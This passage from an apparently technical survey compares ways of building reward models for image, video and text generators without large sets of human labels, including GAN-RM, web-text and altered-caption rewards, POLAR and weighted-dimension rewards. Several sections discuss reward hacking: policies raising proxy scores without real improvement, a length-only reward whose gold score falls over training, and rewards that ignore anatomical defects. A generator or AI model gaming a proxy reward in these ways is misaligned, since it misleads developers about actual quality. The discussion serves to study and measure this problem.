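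Bootstrapping the reward model helped a little. Liu and colleagues used several versions of the model to choose the best of ten SD1.5 images. The chosen images had an average ImageReward of 0.048 with the plain classifier and 0.071 with the bootstrapped one. Averaging several checkpoints of the plain classifier gave 0.067, most of the gain from bootstrapping, without any extra labels. On PickScore, averaging gave less than a third of the gain from bootstrapping. CLIPScore fell slightly with bootstrapping. FID is around 14 in this test but 68.51 in the main results for what seems to be the same set-up. The two tests presumably used different reference sets or sample sizes, so their FID values can't be compared.

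### How fair the comparison is

FID favours GAN-RM because it measures what the classifier rewards. Liu and colleagues calculate it against JourneyDB, the collection that supplied the target images. FID can also conflict with human preference. For example, DiffusionDPO raised SDXL's ImageReward by 0.243 but made its FID slightly worse.

PickScore, by contrast, favours DiffusionDPO, because both were trained on the same labels. This makes GAN-RM's higher PickScore on SD1.5 more impressive and may explain part of its deficit on SDXL. But DiffusionDPO also scores higher on SDXL under ImageReward and HPS, which were trained on other people's choices.

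None of the three preference scorers was used to train GAN-RM, so the improvement in their scores is good evidence that the classifier learned something people value. But the scorers are not fully independent of GAN-RM. PickScore and HPS are versions of CLIP, and GAN-RM's classifier is built on a CLIP encoder, so a flaw that barely affects CLIP's encoding might not lower the reward or those two scores. ImageReward is a safer check because it is built on BLIP.

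All three can also miss obvious defects. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of generated images in which one image had artifacts, such as duplicated limbs or a bent tennis racket, and the other had none. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. ImageReward did so in 68%, counting ties as half. A policy could therefore raise these scores without getting any better at drawing hands.

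In response, Hong and colleagues built another reward from a small dataset. They sorted about 200 generated images by whether they contained artifacts, then refined the written instruction given to a vision-language model until it separated the two groups well. The resulting reward scored the clean image higher in 80% of the pairs. Unlike GAN-RM's targets and negatives, both groups came from the same kind of image generator and were sorted by a single fault. This leaves a classifier fewer irrelevant differences to learn, but someone has to judge every image. Hong and colleagues used the reward only to supplement others.

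Liu and colleagues' user study is the only direct human evidence for GAN-RM. Fourteen volunteers compared images from the untuned SD1.5 with images from the version trained by DPO, for 50 prompts, and preferred the trained version 74.4% of the time. Even if only the 50 prompts count as independent observations, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the improvement over the untuned model is convincing. But the volunteers saw no images from DiffusionDPO or SDXL, so the study can't show that GAN-RM matches human labels.

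In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred the image quality of a discriminator-trained generator to that of one trained on PickScore in 93.5% of comparisons. They also found that 200 reference images worked about as well as 1,000. However, both their method and their generator differ from GAN-RM's.

GAN-RM and DiffusionDPO differ in their training prompts, number of rounds and the contrast within each pair. They also differ in where their images come from. GAN-RM ranks the current policy's outputs, whereas DiffusionDPO uses Pick-a-Pic images, which came from other models, including Dreamlike and a test version of SDXL. The source of the images matters even when training doesn't compare good images with bad ones. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) reports that simple fine-tuning on Pick-a-Pic images greatly improved SD1.5 but made SDXL worse, and attributes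 this partly to the images being better than SD1.5's own outputs but worse than SDXL's.

A cleaner test would compare GAN-RM with a label-trained scorer such as ImageReward, using the same starting policy and pool of images. Each would choose the best and worst of ten images, DPO would train on both sets of pairs with the same settings, and people would judge the results. Liu and colleagues report no such test. They also don't report best-of-ten selection with a label-trained scorer, which would have needed no training. They give a single figure for each method, without repeated training runs, so small gaps such as 0.217 against 0.240 mean little. They last revised the paper in June 2025, ten days after posting it, and no independent replication appears to have followed.

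### Where the 500 images came from

JourneyDB's main collection consists of images made by Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Sun, Pan and colleagues (*JourneyDB*, 2023) downloaded them from a public chat channel where users typed prompts, received pictures and chose the one they preferred, which Midjourney then enlarged. Every image in the collection is larger than 1024 by 1024 pixels, which suggests that many are these enlarged favourites.

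Nobody labelled anything for GAN-RM, but people had probably already chosen many of its 500 target images over alternatives. Training uses neither the rejected images nor any record of the choices, but the targets still owe some of their quality to those choices. They are closer to the preferred images from 500 comparisons than to a random sample.

The target images also came largely from Midjourney, so part of GAN-RM's gain is probably indirect distillation, in which a weaker model learns to resemble a stronger one. The policy trains only on its own outputs, sorted by how much they look like Midjourney's. Distillation would explain why SD1.5, the older and weaker generator, gained so much more than SDXL. It also fits the small effect of adding targets, since 50 examples should be enough to recognise a distinctive house style. Neither point is conclusive, and SDXL may have needed different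 training settings.

Distillation is a good way to improve a generator, but it requires a better generator to copy. Someone improving the best available model would need other targets, such as photographs or a selection of the model's own best outputs. Liu and colleagues did not try either for image quality.

*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a classifier reward can work without a stronger generator. Its targets come from the image generator's original training data. The reward is otherwise built much as in GAN-RM, from a classifier on a frozen encoder. Training the SiT generator with this reward lowered its FID from 9.38 to 2.62, measured without guidance (a common technique for sharpening images). Scores from human-preference models also rose, although those models were not used in training.

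Beltran-Velez and colleagues offer two reasons why a generator can learn something new from data it has already been trained on. First, ordinary training corrects the generator on training images with noise added, but when the generator makes a picture, it works from its own earlier steps, and small errors can lead to inputs unlike any it was trained on. Second, ordinary training penalises errors by their numerical size, but a few misplaced pixels can determine whether a hand looks right. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because it scores the finished picture.

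They illustrate this with two copies of SD1.5. They trained the first by reinforcement learning on ImageReward and used ordinary training to make the second imitate the first's outputs. The second copy's reward levelled off well below the first's. The same reasoning may explain why training a classifier on 500 images could be more useful than fine-tuning a generator directly on them. The GAN-RM experiments don't include that comparison either.

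Beltran-Velez and colleagues use the pretrained encoder to limit how much irrelevant artifacts affect the reward. In theory, their method makes the smallest change to the generator that matches the targets in every respect the encoder can represent. Their experiments don't show whether 500 images are enough, because the targets come from a whole training set. They also suggest combining the classifier reward with a human-preference reward. Training on human preferences after the classifier stage balanced preference scores and realism better than training on preferences alone, with less oversaturated colour.

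### Video

The 500 targets in GAN-RM's video experiment are clips from Artgrid, a stock footage library, which avoids the problem of copying another generator. The encoder is ViCLIP, a video counterpart of CLIP. The policy, VideoCrafter2, generated three videos for each of 5,000 prompts. One round of DPO on the best and worst of each three raised its VBench score from 80.44 to 81.38.

VideoDPO, whose reward combines the outputs of many specialised models, reaches 81.93. GAN-RM therefore got about 63% of VideoDPO's improvement with much less engineering. VBench may favour VideoDPO somewhat, because both combine separate measures of quality into a score. GAN-RM also reduced the distance between generated and target videos, on a measure similar to FID, from 1,021.77 to 983.28.

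This gain is modest, and it was measured on one generator without a user study. It still suggests that real footage can serve as targets. But stock footage differs from generated video in lighting, camera work and subject matter as well as quality, and VBench can't show which of these differences the policy learned. Liu and colleagues note that they tested only short clips.

### The safety run

Liu and colleagues also used GAN-RM to make the image generators produce less violent, sexual or otherwise inappropriate content. For this they used far more than a few hundred examples, training the classifier on 15,690 safe images and images from 15,690 unsafe prompts, and the policy on 62,760 pairs.

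| Policy and method | Inappropriate outputs | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, untuned | 42 | 110.06 | 0.698 |
| SD1.5, best of ten | 34 | 113.44 | 0.659 |
| SD1.5, DPO | 18 | 118.39 | 0.591 |
| SDXL, untuned | 51 | 119.95 | 0.673 |
| SDXL, best of ten | 43 | 115.66 | 0.671 |
| SDXL, DPO | 17 | 125.78 | 0.613 |

The reward clearly worked as intended. Rewards trained on labels can instead make images less safe. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* warns that training on PickScore may produce more sexual or violent images, because many of Pick-a-Pic's prompts asked for them. By choosing safe targets, a developer can pursue an aim that the annotators of an existing dataset never had.

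But the trained policies follow their prompts less closely and have a worse FID, measured here against photographs from the COCO dataset. Liu and colleagues write that the method preserves image quality, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The fall in CLIPScore may be an ordinary trade-off between safety and following the prompt. If a prompt asks for a severed head, a safe picture has to depart from it, so CLIPScore will drop even if the policy does exactly what its developers want. It would be more worrying if CLIPScore also fell on harmless prompts, because the policy would then have lost some of its ability to follow instructions for no benefit. Liu and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of prompt.

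The second possibility is plausible because the classifier doesn't see the prompt, so a quiet landscape gets a high score whatever the user asked for. For an unsafe prompt, the safest of ten images will often be the one that matches the prompt least, and DPO then trains the policy to produce images like it. Only DPO's built-in penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits this.

On SD1.5, best-of-ten selection lost about 0.005 of CLIPScore for each point that inappropriate outputs fell, and DPO lost about the same, which is consistent with a steady trade-off. On SDXL, DPO pushed harder and lost about seven times as much per point as selection did. Each generator has only three measurements, so neither pattern is firm.

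Detecting over-optimisation would require people to rate images from several stages of training, both for safety and for whether they match the prompt, and a plot of those ratings against the reward. The paper includes no such plot for safety or image quality, either in the main text or in the appendix. In the image-quality experiment, the preference scores were still rising slowly in the third round, but the volunteers judged only the finished model, and nobody continued the training to see when the scores would start to fall.

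## Reward models trained on automatically constructed comparisons

When developers construct comparisons by rule, they can give the two outputs in a pair the same author, length and style, so that a reward model has little to learn from except the intended difference. They don't have this control with a folder of target images.

### Real continuations against misplaced ones

Fan and colleagues start from web pages about mathematics. They join the pages into one long stream, cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens (words or parts of words) and split each chunk into an opening of 512 tokens and a continuation of 1,024. A batch holds B chunks. For each opening, the continuation that really followed it counts as the better output, and the continuations of the other B − 1 chunks count as worse ones. With s(p, r) as the score of continuation r after opening p, the main loss is the average, over every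 opening i and every other chunk j, of

−ln sigmoid(s(pᵢ, rᵢ) − s(pᵢ, rⱼ)).

The loss is again Bradley-Terry. Each batch of 32 chunks gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons, so the full training budget of 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 chunks, gives roughly 220,000 if each chunk appears once.

A second term, score centring, keeps the scores for a prompt from rising or falling together, which the Bradley-Terry loss alone would allow. It adds the real continuation's squared score to the average squared score of the misplaced ones and multiplies the sum by 0.01. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 have the same Bradley-Terry loss as 0.4 and −0.4, but centring adds about 203 to the loss for the first pair and 0.003 for the second. Centring also discourages very large margins, which are rarely justified when the labels are this noisy. It raised the average gain on the main benchmark from 6.4 to 7.7 points,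 and without it, best-of-N selection got worse at large N.

The misplaced continuations are a more or less random sample of the corpus, so the ideal score is the logarithm of another density ratio: the probability of a continuation after this particular opening, divided by its probability in the corpus as a whole. This measures how well the continuation fits the opening, which is not the same as quality. Li and colleagues give an example in which quality has no effect on the score. Suppose 90% of the statements in a corpus are correct, whatever their topic. An opening about triangles makes correct and incorrect statements about triangles more probable by the same factor, so both get the same score. The problem may be less severe in mathematics, since a valid next step is more likely than an invalid one to follow a given derivation. Fan and colleagues suggest something similar, although they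 say they chose mathematics mainly because it makes transfer to other subjects easy to measure.

A reward model can succeed by matching topics if the misplaced continuations are about something else entirely, but it has to learn more when they resemble the real one. This probably explains why the way the text was split had the largest effect in the experiments. The average score on RewardBench 2, a public test of how often a reward model picks the best answer, rose by 7.7 points over the untrained model when chunks could begin and end mid-sentence, and by 0.8 points when the program kept sentences whole.

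This result is surprising, because grammar alone is enough to match the two halves of a split sentence. But packing whole sentences into blocks meant discarding many passages, which left each batch with chunks from unrelated pages. Without that restriction, many of the chunks in a batch were neighbours from the same page, with the same topic and notation. The experiment changed both where the text was cut and which chunks shared a batch, so it can't separate the two effects.

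Larger batches also helped, since they supply more misplaced continuations for every opening:

| Chunks per batch | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Gain on its maths questions | Gain on its safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
| 32 | 7.7 | 16.1 | 5.4 |

Replacing the better of two mathematical web collections with the other reduced the average gain from 7.7 to 5.3 points. All these figures come from one language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and each is the highest point on a training curve. They are slightly too high because the same benchmark was used to choose that point and to score it.

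### How the web-trained reward models compare

The gain of 7.7 points starts from a low base. Llama-3.2-3B with a random scoring layer averages about 26% on RewardBench 2 over five random seeds, and the trained version reaches 36.2%. The best of the web-trained reward models, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reaches 57.0%. Fan and colleagues point out that all of their models rank in the top ten for their size, but the smallest model ranks third in a group of only four.

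The label-trained models in the comparison come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which used millions of curated preference pairs. The Skywork model with 3 billion parameters scores 74.7%. The one with 0.6 billion scores 61.3%, which is still higher than the web-trained model with over ten times as many parameters. By this measure, training on web text falls far short of training on preference labels.

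The gap is smaller when the reward models choose among a policy's answers. Fan and colleagues tested best-of-N selection with up to 32 answers on maths problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH500), instruction following, and judging whether a statement is hateful. Selecting with the web-trained 7B model usually gave better results than taking a single answer, especially with larger policies. The Skywork models were stronger in most settings, but the 7B model matched or beat at least one of them on MATH500 and on judging hateful statements. Fan and colleagues summarise each result by its best accuracy at any N, which hides any decline at larger N.

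Fan and colleagues also trained two policies on maths problems with GRPO. Their results table includes a control that few papers run, a reward model with a random scoring layer and no reward training. The figures are percentages of test problems solved.

| Source of the reward | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No GRPO training | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
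| Untrained reward model, 7B | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Web-trained reward model, 7B | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The smaller policy's MATH score rose by 15.2 points with the web-trained reward model, but it rose by 13.1 with the untrained control. Fan and colleagues don't explain why a random score helps so much. Perhaps it favoured answers short enough to finish within the 512-token limit, or answers that stated the result in a form the checking program could read. The web training itself added between 0.7 and 2.1 points. The gain appeared in all four columns, which is some evidence that the effect is real, but each figure is the best of five passes through the data in a single run. The web-trained model's lead over Skywork in the last column amounts to two or three problems out of about 1,300.

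The same web training looks more valuable as preparation for human labels. Fan and colleagues further trained the Llama-3.2-3B reward model on a mixture of four curated preference datasets. It gained 10.4 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 6.5 for the plain language model trained on the same mixture. On the safety questions, the gains were 24.4 and 8.1 points, respectively. Starting from the instruction-tuned version of Llama gave the largest overall gain, 13.1 points, so the web training provided much of the benefit of instruction tuning, but not all of it.

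The main argument for the method is its low cost. Fan and colleagues estimate the saving over AI feedback by pricing UltraFeedback, a dataset of 340,025 pairs, which would cost about $2,170 to produce, or 0.6 cents per pair, if a model of GPT-4o's class both wrote and judged the answers. At that price, cost is little reason for a developer who is content with AI feedback to avoid it. The saving matters much more compared with human annotation, which the estimate leaves out.

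### One wrong fact in a caption

Li and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the web-text method, moved from misplaced outputs to damaged ones. They take a caption that a person wrote for a photograph and change a fact in it. One of their altered captions begins as follows:

- Original: "photograph showcases two distinct rings standing upright"
- Altered: "photograph showcases three distinct rings sitting upright"

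The reward model learns to score the original higher. Both captions have the same author, style and number of words, so the model can't use any of these to tell them apart. Word substitutions like this make up about two thirds of the training pairs. In the rest, the program attaches the ending of another caption, shuffles the sentences and drops some of them, or uses a caption from a different image. Those changes make the worse caption about 5% shorter on average, so the model could still rely partly on length. One processor core builds 22,000 pairs in ten seconds.

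Pairing each caption with an altered version of itself gives the reward model a signal about caption quality, which pairing it with a caption from another image does not. Suppose 90% of the original captions are correct, and every alteration turns a correct caption into an incorrect one or the reverse. The original is then the correct version in 90% of pairs, and the ideal score is higher for the correct version by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The errors in the other 10% of captions weaken the signal but don't reverse it. If the negatives were captions from other images, the gap would be zero.

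The experiments support this. Li and colleagues trained one reward model only on captions from other images. It reached 99% accuracy on its training task but did slightly worse than the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench. Captions of different photographs are easy to tell apart by subject, as are chunks of unrelated web pages. The number of changed words hardly mattered, since one substitution per caption worked as well as an average of 13.6.

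Li and colleagues' reward model has very few learned weights, only 2,048 in the smallest version. They leave a Qwen3-VL vision-language model unchanged, average the features that one of its middle layers computes for the caption's tokens, and multiply the average by the learned weights. Accuracy depends heavily on which layer is used, and they chose it with a labelled benchmark, the only decision that used human labels. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer, while none of the changes they tried to the loss, the number of pairs or the length of training moved the benchmark score by more than 1.4 points.

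On VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 labelled answer pairs that were not used to choose the layer, the 32-billion-parameter version picks the better answer 72.4% of the time. This is clearly above GPT-4o's published score of 65.8%, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and 60% of the pairs test for hallucination (claims about things that aren't in the picture), the kind of error the training pairs contain. The head (the small scoring layer) gets 81.0% of the hallucination pairs right, 66.3% of the reasoning pairs and only 47.5% of the general ones, slightly below guessing. On another benchmark, MMRB2, asking the same Qwen model to write out a verdict scored 64.6% and the head scored 59.9%, though the head needs less compute because it generates no text.

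### The comparison with RLAIF-V

Li and colleagues also trained the same kind of head on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated dataset of answers about images. A head trained on the same number of altered-caption pairs scored 3 to 4 points higher on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench and 2 to 5 points higher on VL-RewardBench. It did better even on hallucination, the problem RLAIF-V was built to address.

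The result is not direct evidence about human annotation, because a model produced RLAIF-V's preferences. The heads were also trained on different amounts of text, 6.1 million tokens for the altered captions and 2.6 million for RLAIF-V, because the captions are 2.4 times as long as RLAIF-V's answers.

More importantly, the altered captions' lead partly disappears when the whole model is trained on RLAIF-V. A linear head on a frozen model reached only 55% accuracy on held-out RLAIF-V pairs, barely above chance, so it had hardly learned what distinguishes the answers in each pair. When Li and colleagues trained the whole 2-billion-parameter model on the same pairs, its score on the main categories rose from 54.4% to 61.3%, above the 57.4% to 58.4% of the heads trained on altered captions. On VL-RewardBench, after removing questions that overlap with RLAIF-V, it scored 72.7% and the best altered-caption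 head scored 74.7%, which they regard as level. The altered captions seem to teach a distinction simple enough for a few thousand weights to learn, which is useful when computation is scarce but doesn't mean they contain more information than RLAIF-V.

### Similar benchmark scores, different rewards

Two reward models can agree with human labels equally often and still reward different things. Li and colleagues showed this by sorting their altered captions by how much the change lowered CLIP's measure of agreement between picture and caption. They trained one head on the quarter of pairs with the largest drop and another on the quarter with the smallest. The two heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% respectively on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench, the smallest-drop head did better on hallucination pairs, with 78.4% against 72.0%, but worse on reasoning, with 56.8%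 against 63.4%.

The gap on hallucination is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not chance, though each head comes from one training run. It isn't clear what the heads learned differently. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens, and in 43% of the pairs the change came later than that, so the sorting partly separates early changes from late ones. Whatever the explanation, someone choosing between the heads could not tell them apart using the first benchmark.

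Benchmark scores were no better at predicting which reward model would pick good outputs. The figures below are averages over two sets of images and two policies, from the same best-of-16 caption test in which the head trained on human captions did badly.

| How the caption was chosen | Captions mentioning an absent object |
|---|---|
| Policy's most probable words, no selection | 37.1% |
| Random choice among 16 | 39.1% |
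| Head trained on altered captions, 8B | 39.7% |
| Head trained on the policy's verified errors, 2B | 32.1% |
| Perfect choice among 16 | 7.7% |

The 8B head does no better than chance at picking the most truthful of 16 independently written captions, even though it gets 76.5% of the hallucination pairs on VL-RewardBench right. Li and colleagues also mixed copies of captions, each with one deliberate error, in with the policy's own captions. Every scorer they tried ranked at least 93% of the originals above their altered copies. So the head can detect a false detail when the rest of the caption is the same, but independently written captions differ in many other ways that also affect the score.

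Results were less discouraging on questions with a definite answer. Li and colleagues wrote 500 hard questions with Claude's help, on which the 8B policy was often confidently wrong. The policy's most common answer was right 66.8% of the time. The 2B head's choices were right 77.6% of the time and the 8B head's 74.0%, although the 2B head had the lower benchmark score. But the answer to which an untrained 2B model assigned the highest probability was right 76.0% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 2B head's result. On two standard sets of questions, the policy's most common answer was right more often than the heads' choices.

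Li and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing a reward model should test it on samples from their own policy. This seems like good advice for any reward model, since the argument doesn't depend on how the labels were made.

### Training on the policy's own errors

Li and colleagues changed the comparisons again to train the head in the fourth row of the table above. They gathered candidates that the policy had already produced, used a program to check each one, and paired correct outputs with incorrect ones for the same prompt. The program checks captions for objects that aren't in the picture and compares answers to questions with a key. This gave 3,462 pairs, 70% of them from questions.

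The retrained head cut the share of captions that mentioned absent objects by 5.1 percentage points compared with the policy's unselected output (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). When Li and colleagues left one set of caption prompts out of training, the head still reduced errors on that set by 4.1 points. Although the retrained head was the most useful of the three heads for captions, it scored lowest on VL-RewardBench, at 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the 2B and 8B heads trained on altered captions.

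This is fairly clearly because benchmark pairs contain other models' answers and errors that annotators singled out, which altered captions imitate well, while the verified pairs contain the policy's own successes and failures, which the head will have to sort. However, the program that labelled the training captions also measured the result, so the head might have learned to favour captions that mention fewer things. Ruling this out would require a separate measure of accuracy. The checking also depends on human work, because it uses answer keys and lists of the objects in each photograph that people compiled earlier.

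The method also worked for image generation, though with wider margins of error. For each of 160 difficult prompts, such as those asking for particular numbers and colours of objects, a generator made 12 images, and an object detector checked them. An image chosen at random passed 76.5% of the time. Choosing with a head trained on 3,000 verified pairs raised this by 5.4 points (confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3), with CLIP by 3.0 points, and with heads trained on images from altered prompts by 2.5 points. Choosing with a 2B head trained only on altered captions lowered it by 6.5 points.

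The results so far concern selection. When Li and colleagues used the pairs to train the policy itself, the labels made little difference. One round of DPO reduced the share of captions that mentioned absent objects from 44.6% to 41.4% with verified pairs and to 41.2% with pairs whose winners were chosen at random. Pairs chosen by the 8B head reduced it to 39.0%, but they also shortened the captions by 7%, which leaves fewer opportunities for error. The verified pairs did best when measured by the proportion of all mentioned objects that were absent, at 7.3% against 8.2% for random pairs and 8.3% before training.

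With 500 captions, most of these gaps are too small to interpret. The training was also mild, so a longer run might have separated good labels from random ones. But the random pairs serve as a control, as the untrained reward model did in the GRPO experiment. In both cases, an uninformative signal produced much of an improvement that one would otherwise have credited to the reward. Without such a control, an improved policy is weak evidence that the comparisons used to train it were informative.

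### Recognising which model wrote an answer

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method that builds comparisons based on which language model wrote each answer. For each prompt, it takes two answers from one model in a large pool and a third answer from another. The reward model takes as input the prompt, one of the two answers from the same model as a reference, and a candidate answer. It learns, through the Bradley-Terry loss, to give a higher score to a candidate from the same model as the reference.

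At this stage no answer counts as good or bad. The standard of quality comes from the reference supplied later, which can be written by a person or a strong model. The reward then depends on how closely the candidate resembles something the reference's author might have written. GAN-RM's classifier uses a similar idea but must be retrained for each set of targets. POLAR avoids this by taking the target as an input, but it needs a reference for every prompt.

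Dou and colleagues argue that this avoids having to define quality in advance, since for any standard that ranks answers in one order, another ranks them in reverse. They also argue on theoretical grounds that the ideal reward is again a log density ratio, this time between the desired policy and the starting one, so learning to measure how far apart two policies are naturally prepares a model to reward one of them.

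Learning to recognise authorship is a problem, as the test with human and model captions showed. A model has habits of phrasing and layout that identify it without making its answers better. POLAR deals with this in a second stage, which uses human labels. Annotators rank three answers from the same model. The best one becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. Since one model wrote all three, its general habits no longer separate them, and the reward model has to learn differences that the annotators cared about. Dou and colleagues describe the ranked set as small. Their method reduces the need for annotation, but the finished reward models still depend on preference labels.

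The version with 7 billion parameters agrees with preference labels on 81.0% of science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for the leading earlier reward models, and on 85.5% of creative writing tasks, compared with 57.9%. On average it is 5.8 points ahead of WorldPM, a reward model with 72 billion parameters trained on preference labels. Some of its lead may come from having a good reference answer to compare against. Ordinary reward models judge an answer without one, which is harder, particularly in science, where the reference may contain the solution.

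Dou and colleagues also trained policies on the scores. The average over 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4% to 56.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 64.5% to 70.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. These figures compare each policy with itself before training, so they don't show how much of the rise an uninformative reward would have produced. The tasks are much more varied than in the maths experiments with web text, and the larger policy's improvement suggests that the method does more than help weak models with formatting.

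## Rewards assembled from chosen quality dimensions

The reward models described so far learn from examples or pairs what makes an output good, whereas people specify this directly when they build a reward from chosen quality dimensions. Anyone can then see why one output scored higher than another, but a quality that nobody listed has no effect on the score.

### From a list of qualities to a score

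The developer names the dimensions, builds a scorer for each or reuses an existing one, rescales the scores to a common range, and chooses weights or a rule for combining them. To check the combined score, the developer measures how often it agrees with people's choices between outputs.

Suppose an image reward is

score = 0.5 × alignment + 0.3 × sharpness + 0.2 × aesthetics,

where alignment means agreement with the prompt and every scorer returns a number from 0 to 1.

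| Image | Alignment | Sharpness | Aesthetics | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Image B has a duplicated limb. None of the three scorers measures anatomy, so B wins, and a policy trained on this score learns to make more images like it.

Changing the weights hardly helps, because A leads only on alignment, and by only 0.05. If sharpness and aesthetics keep their ratio of 3 to 2, A wins only when alignment has more than 83% of the weight, and even then the limb doesn't lower B's score. An anatomy scorer that gave A a 1 and B a 0 would need only about 9% of the weight for A to win. Building that scorer would be hard, since even HPS barely beat chance at spotting such defects in Hong and colleagues' test.

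A weighted sum also lets a high score in one dimension make up for a low score in another. Multiplying the scores prevents this, because an anatomy score of zero would make the product zero. However, one faulty scorer can then give a good output a very low reward.

### Combined scores for video

VBench, the video benchmark used in the GAN-RM experiments, has 16 dimensions in two groups. The quality group includes how steady the subject looks and how smoothly it moves. The semantic group includes whether the video contains the objects, actions and setting specified in the prompt. Pretrained models score the videos that a generator makes from a fixed set of human-written prompts. The published totals are consistent with a weighting of 80% for quality and 20% for semantics.

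VBench grades a whole generator. *VideoDPO* borrows its scorers to grade single videos, with a reward called OmniScore:

| Dimension | How OmniScore measures it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth motion | A network that predicts in-between frames | 4 |
| Lack of flicker | Average change across static frames | 4 |
| Steady subject | Similarity of image features across frames | 4 |
| Imaging quality | A predictor of blur, noise and over-exposure | 4 |
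| Aesthetic quality | A predictor of how beautiful people find a frame | 4 |
| Amount of motion | A network that tracks movement between frames | 4 |
| Agreement with the prompt | ViCLIP's similarity between video and prompt | 1 |

Human judgement enters this reward through the imaging and aesthetic predictors, which learned from people's ratings.

The policy generates four videos for each of 10,000 prompts, and DPO trains it on the highest- and lowest-scoring video for each prompt. Pairs with unusual scores get extra weight because they tend to show a clearer difference. At the published setting, a pair four times as rare as another gets about 2.7 times the weight.

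Training VideoCrafter2 this way raised its VBench total from 80.44 to 81.93, but motion smoothness fell from 97.73 to 92.18, the amount of motion from 42.50 to 32.64 and subject consistency from 96.85 to 95.69, although OmniScore gives each of these dimensions a weight of 4. Semantics improved most, from 73.42 to 77.38, even though agreement with the prompt has only 4% of the total weight. Within semantics, the score for showing the right setting rose from 55.29 to 71.07.

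The weights are a poor guide to a dimension's influence because the reward only has to rank videos made from the same prompt. If those videos differ by 0.01 in smoothness, which has a weight of 4, and by 0.20 in agreement with the prompt, which has a weight of 1, smoothness contributes 0.04 to the difference in reward and agreement contributes 0.20. The extra weight on unusual pairs may also have helped the semantic score, which was 73.32 without it, no better than before training. However, the same VBench figures appear in *VideoDPO*'s test of using two videos per prompt, so one of the tables may contain an error.

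Training on the combined score worked better than training on any one of its parts. Training on prompt agreement alone gave a VBench total of 80.20, aesthetics alone 79.65, and subject steadiness alone 77.05, all below the untrained model. Training on steadiness also reduced steadiness itself, to 94.25. Making separate pairs for four dimensions and pooling them gave 78.26, so the dimensions had to be weighed against each other within each video.

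VBench is an easy test for a reward built from its own scorers. Among preference scorers not used in training, HPS rose only from 0.258 to 0.261 and PickScore stayed at 20.65. The gain on VBench is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the new videos.

### A transparent reward for text

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, built a text reward from features that anyone can compute. For open questions, such as how to make a good first impression, it is

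(number of words / 100) × uniqueness × relevance to the question.

Uniqueness is the share of the answer's three-word sequences that are distinct. Relevance is the similarity between a retrieval model's representations of the question and the answer. A 200-word answer with a uniqueness of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.8 would receive a reward of 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44.

For closed questions, such as how many films a series has, a longer answer is not better, so the reward is uniqueness multiplied by the answer's similarity to a reference answer, rescaled to the range of the length term. GPT-4 sorted the questions into the two types, and Kim and Seo agreed with about 83% of its decisions in a sample of 100.

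They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on this reward and on simpler versions of it, for up to 5,000 steps. Every 500 steps, they scored its answers to 805 prompts with both the transparent reward and a gold reward, StarlingRM-34B. The table gives the rank correlation between the two scores for each of two sets of training prompts. A correlation of 1 means the scores always rise together.

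| Reward used in training | Anthropic-HH prompts | AlpacaFarm prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × uniqueness | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × uniqueness × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Full reward, split by question type | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When length was the only reward, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. An earlier study that had found length to be a good reward stopped training after at most 400 steps, too soon to see the fall.

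Kim and Seo acknowledge that StarlingRM-34B was trained on AI feedback, so the correlations measure agreement with another model's learned score and only indirectly with people. They also compared policies trained on their transparent reward with policies trained on UltraRM-13B, a reward model fitted to a mixture of AI and human preferences. After training on AlpacaFarm prompts, GPT-4 preferred the transparent reward's policy to a fixed baseline 37.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% for UltraRM's policy. On Anthropic-HH prompts, UltraRM's policy did better, with 28.0% compared with 23.4%.

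The split by question type mattered most for skills outside the training goal. On a collection of standard language tasks, the AlpacaFarm policy scored 34.9 both before and after training on the full reward. It scored 22.6 after training on the reward without the split, and 17.3 after training on the gold reward. Yet on RewardBench the full reward picked the better of two answers only 59.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for UltraRM. As with the caption scorers of Li and colleagues, benchmark accuracy poorly predicted how useful a reward was.

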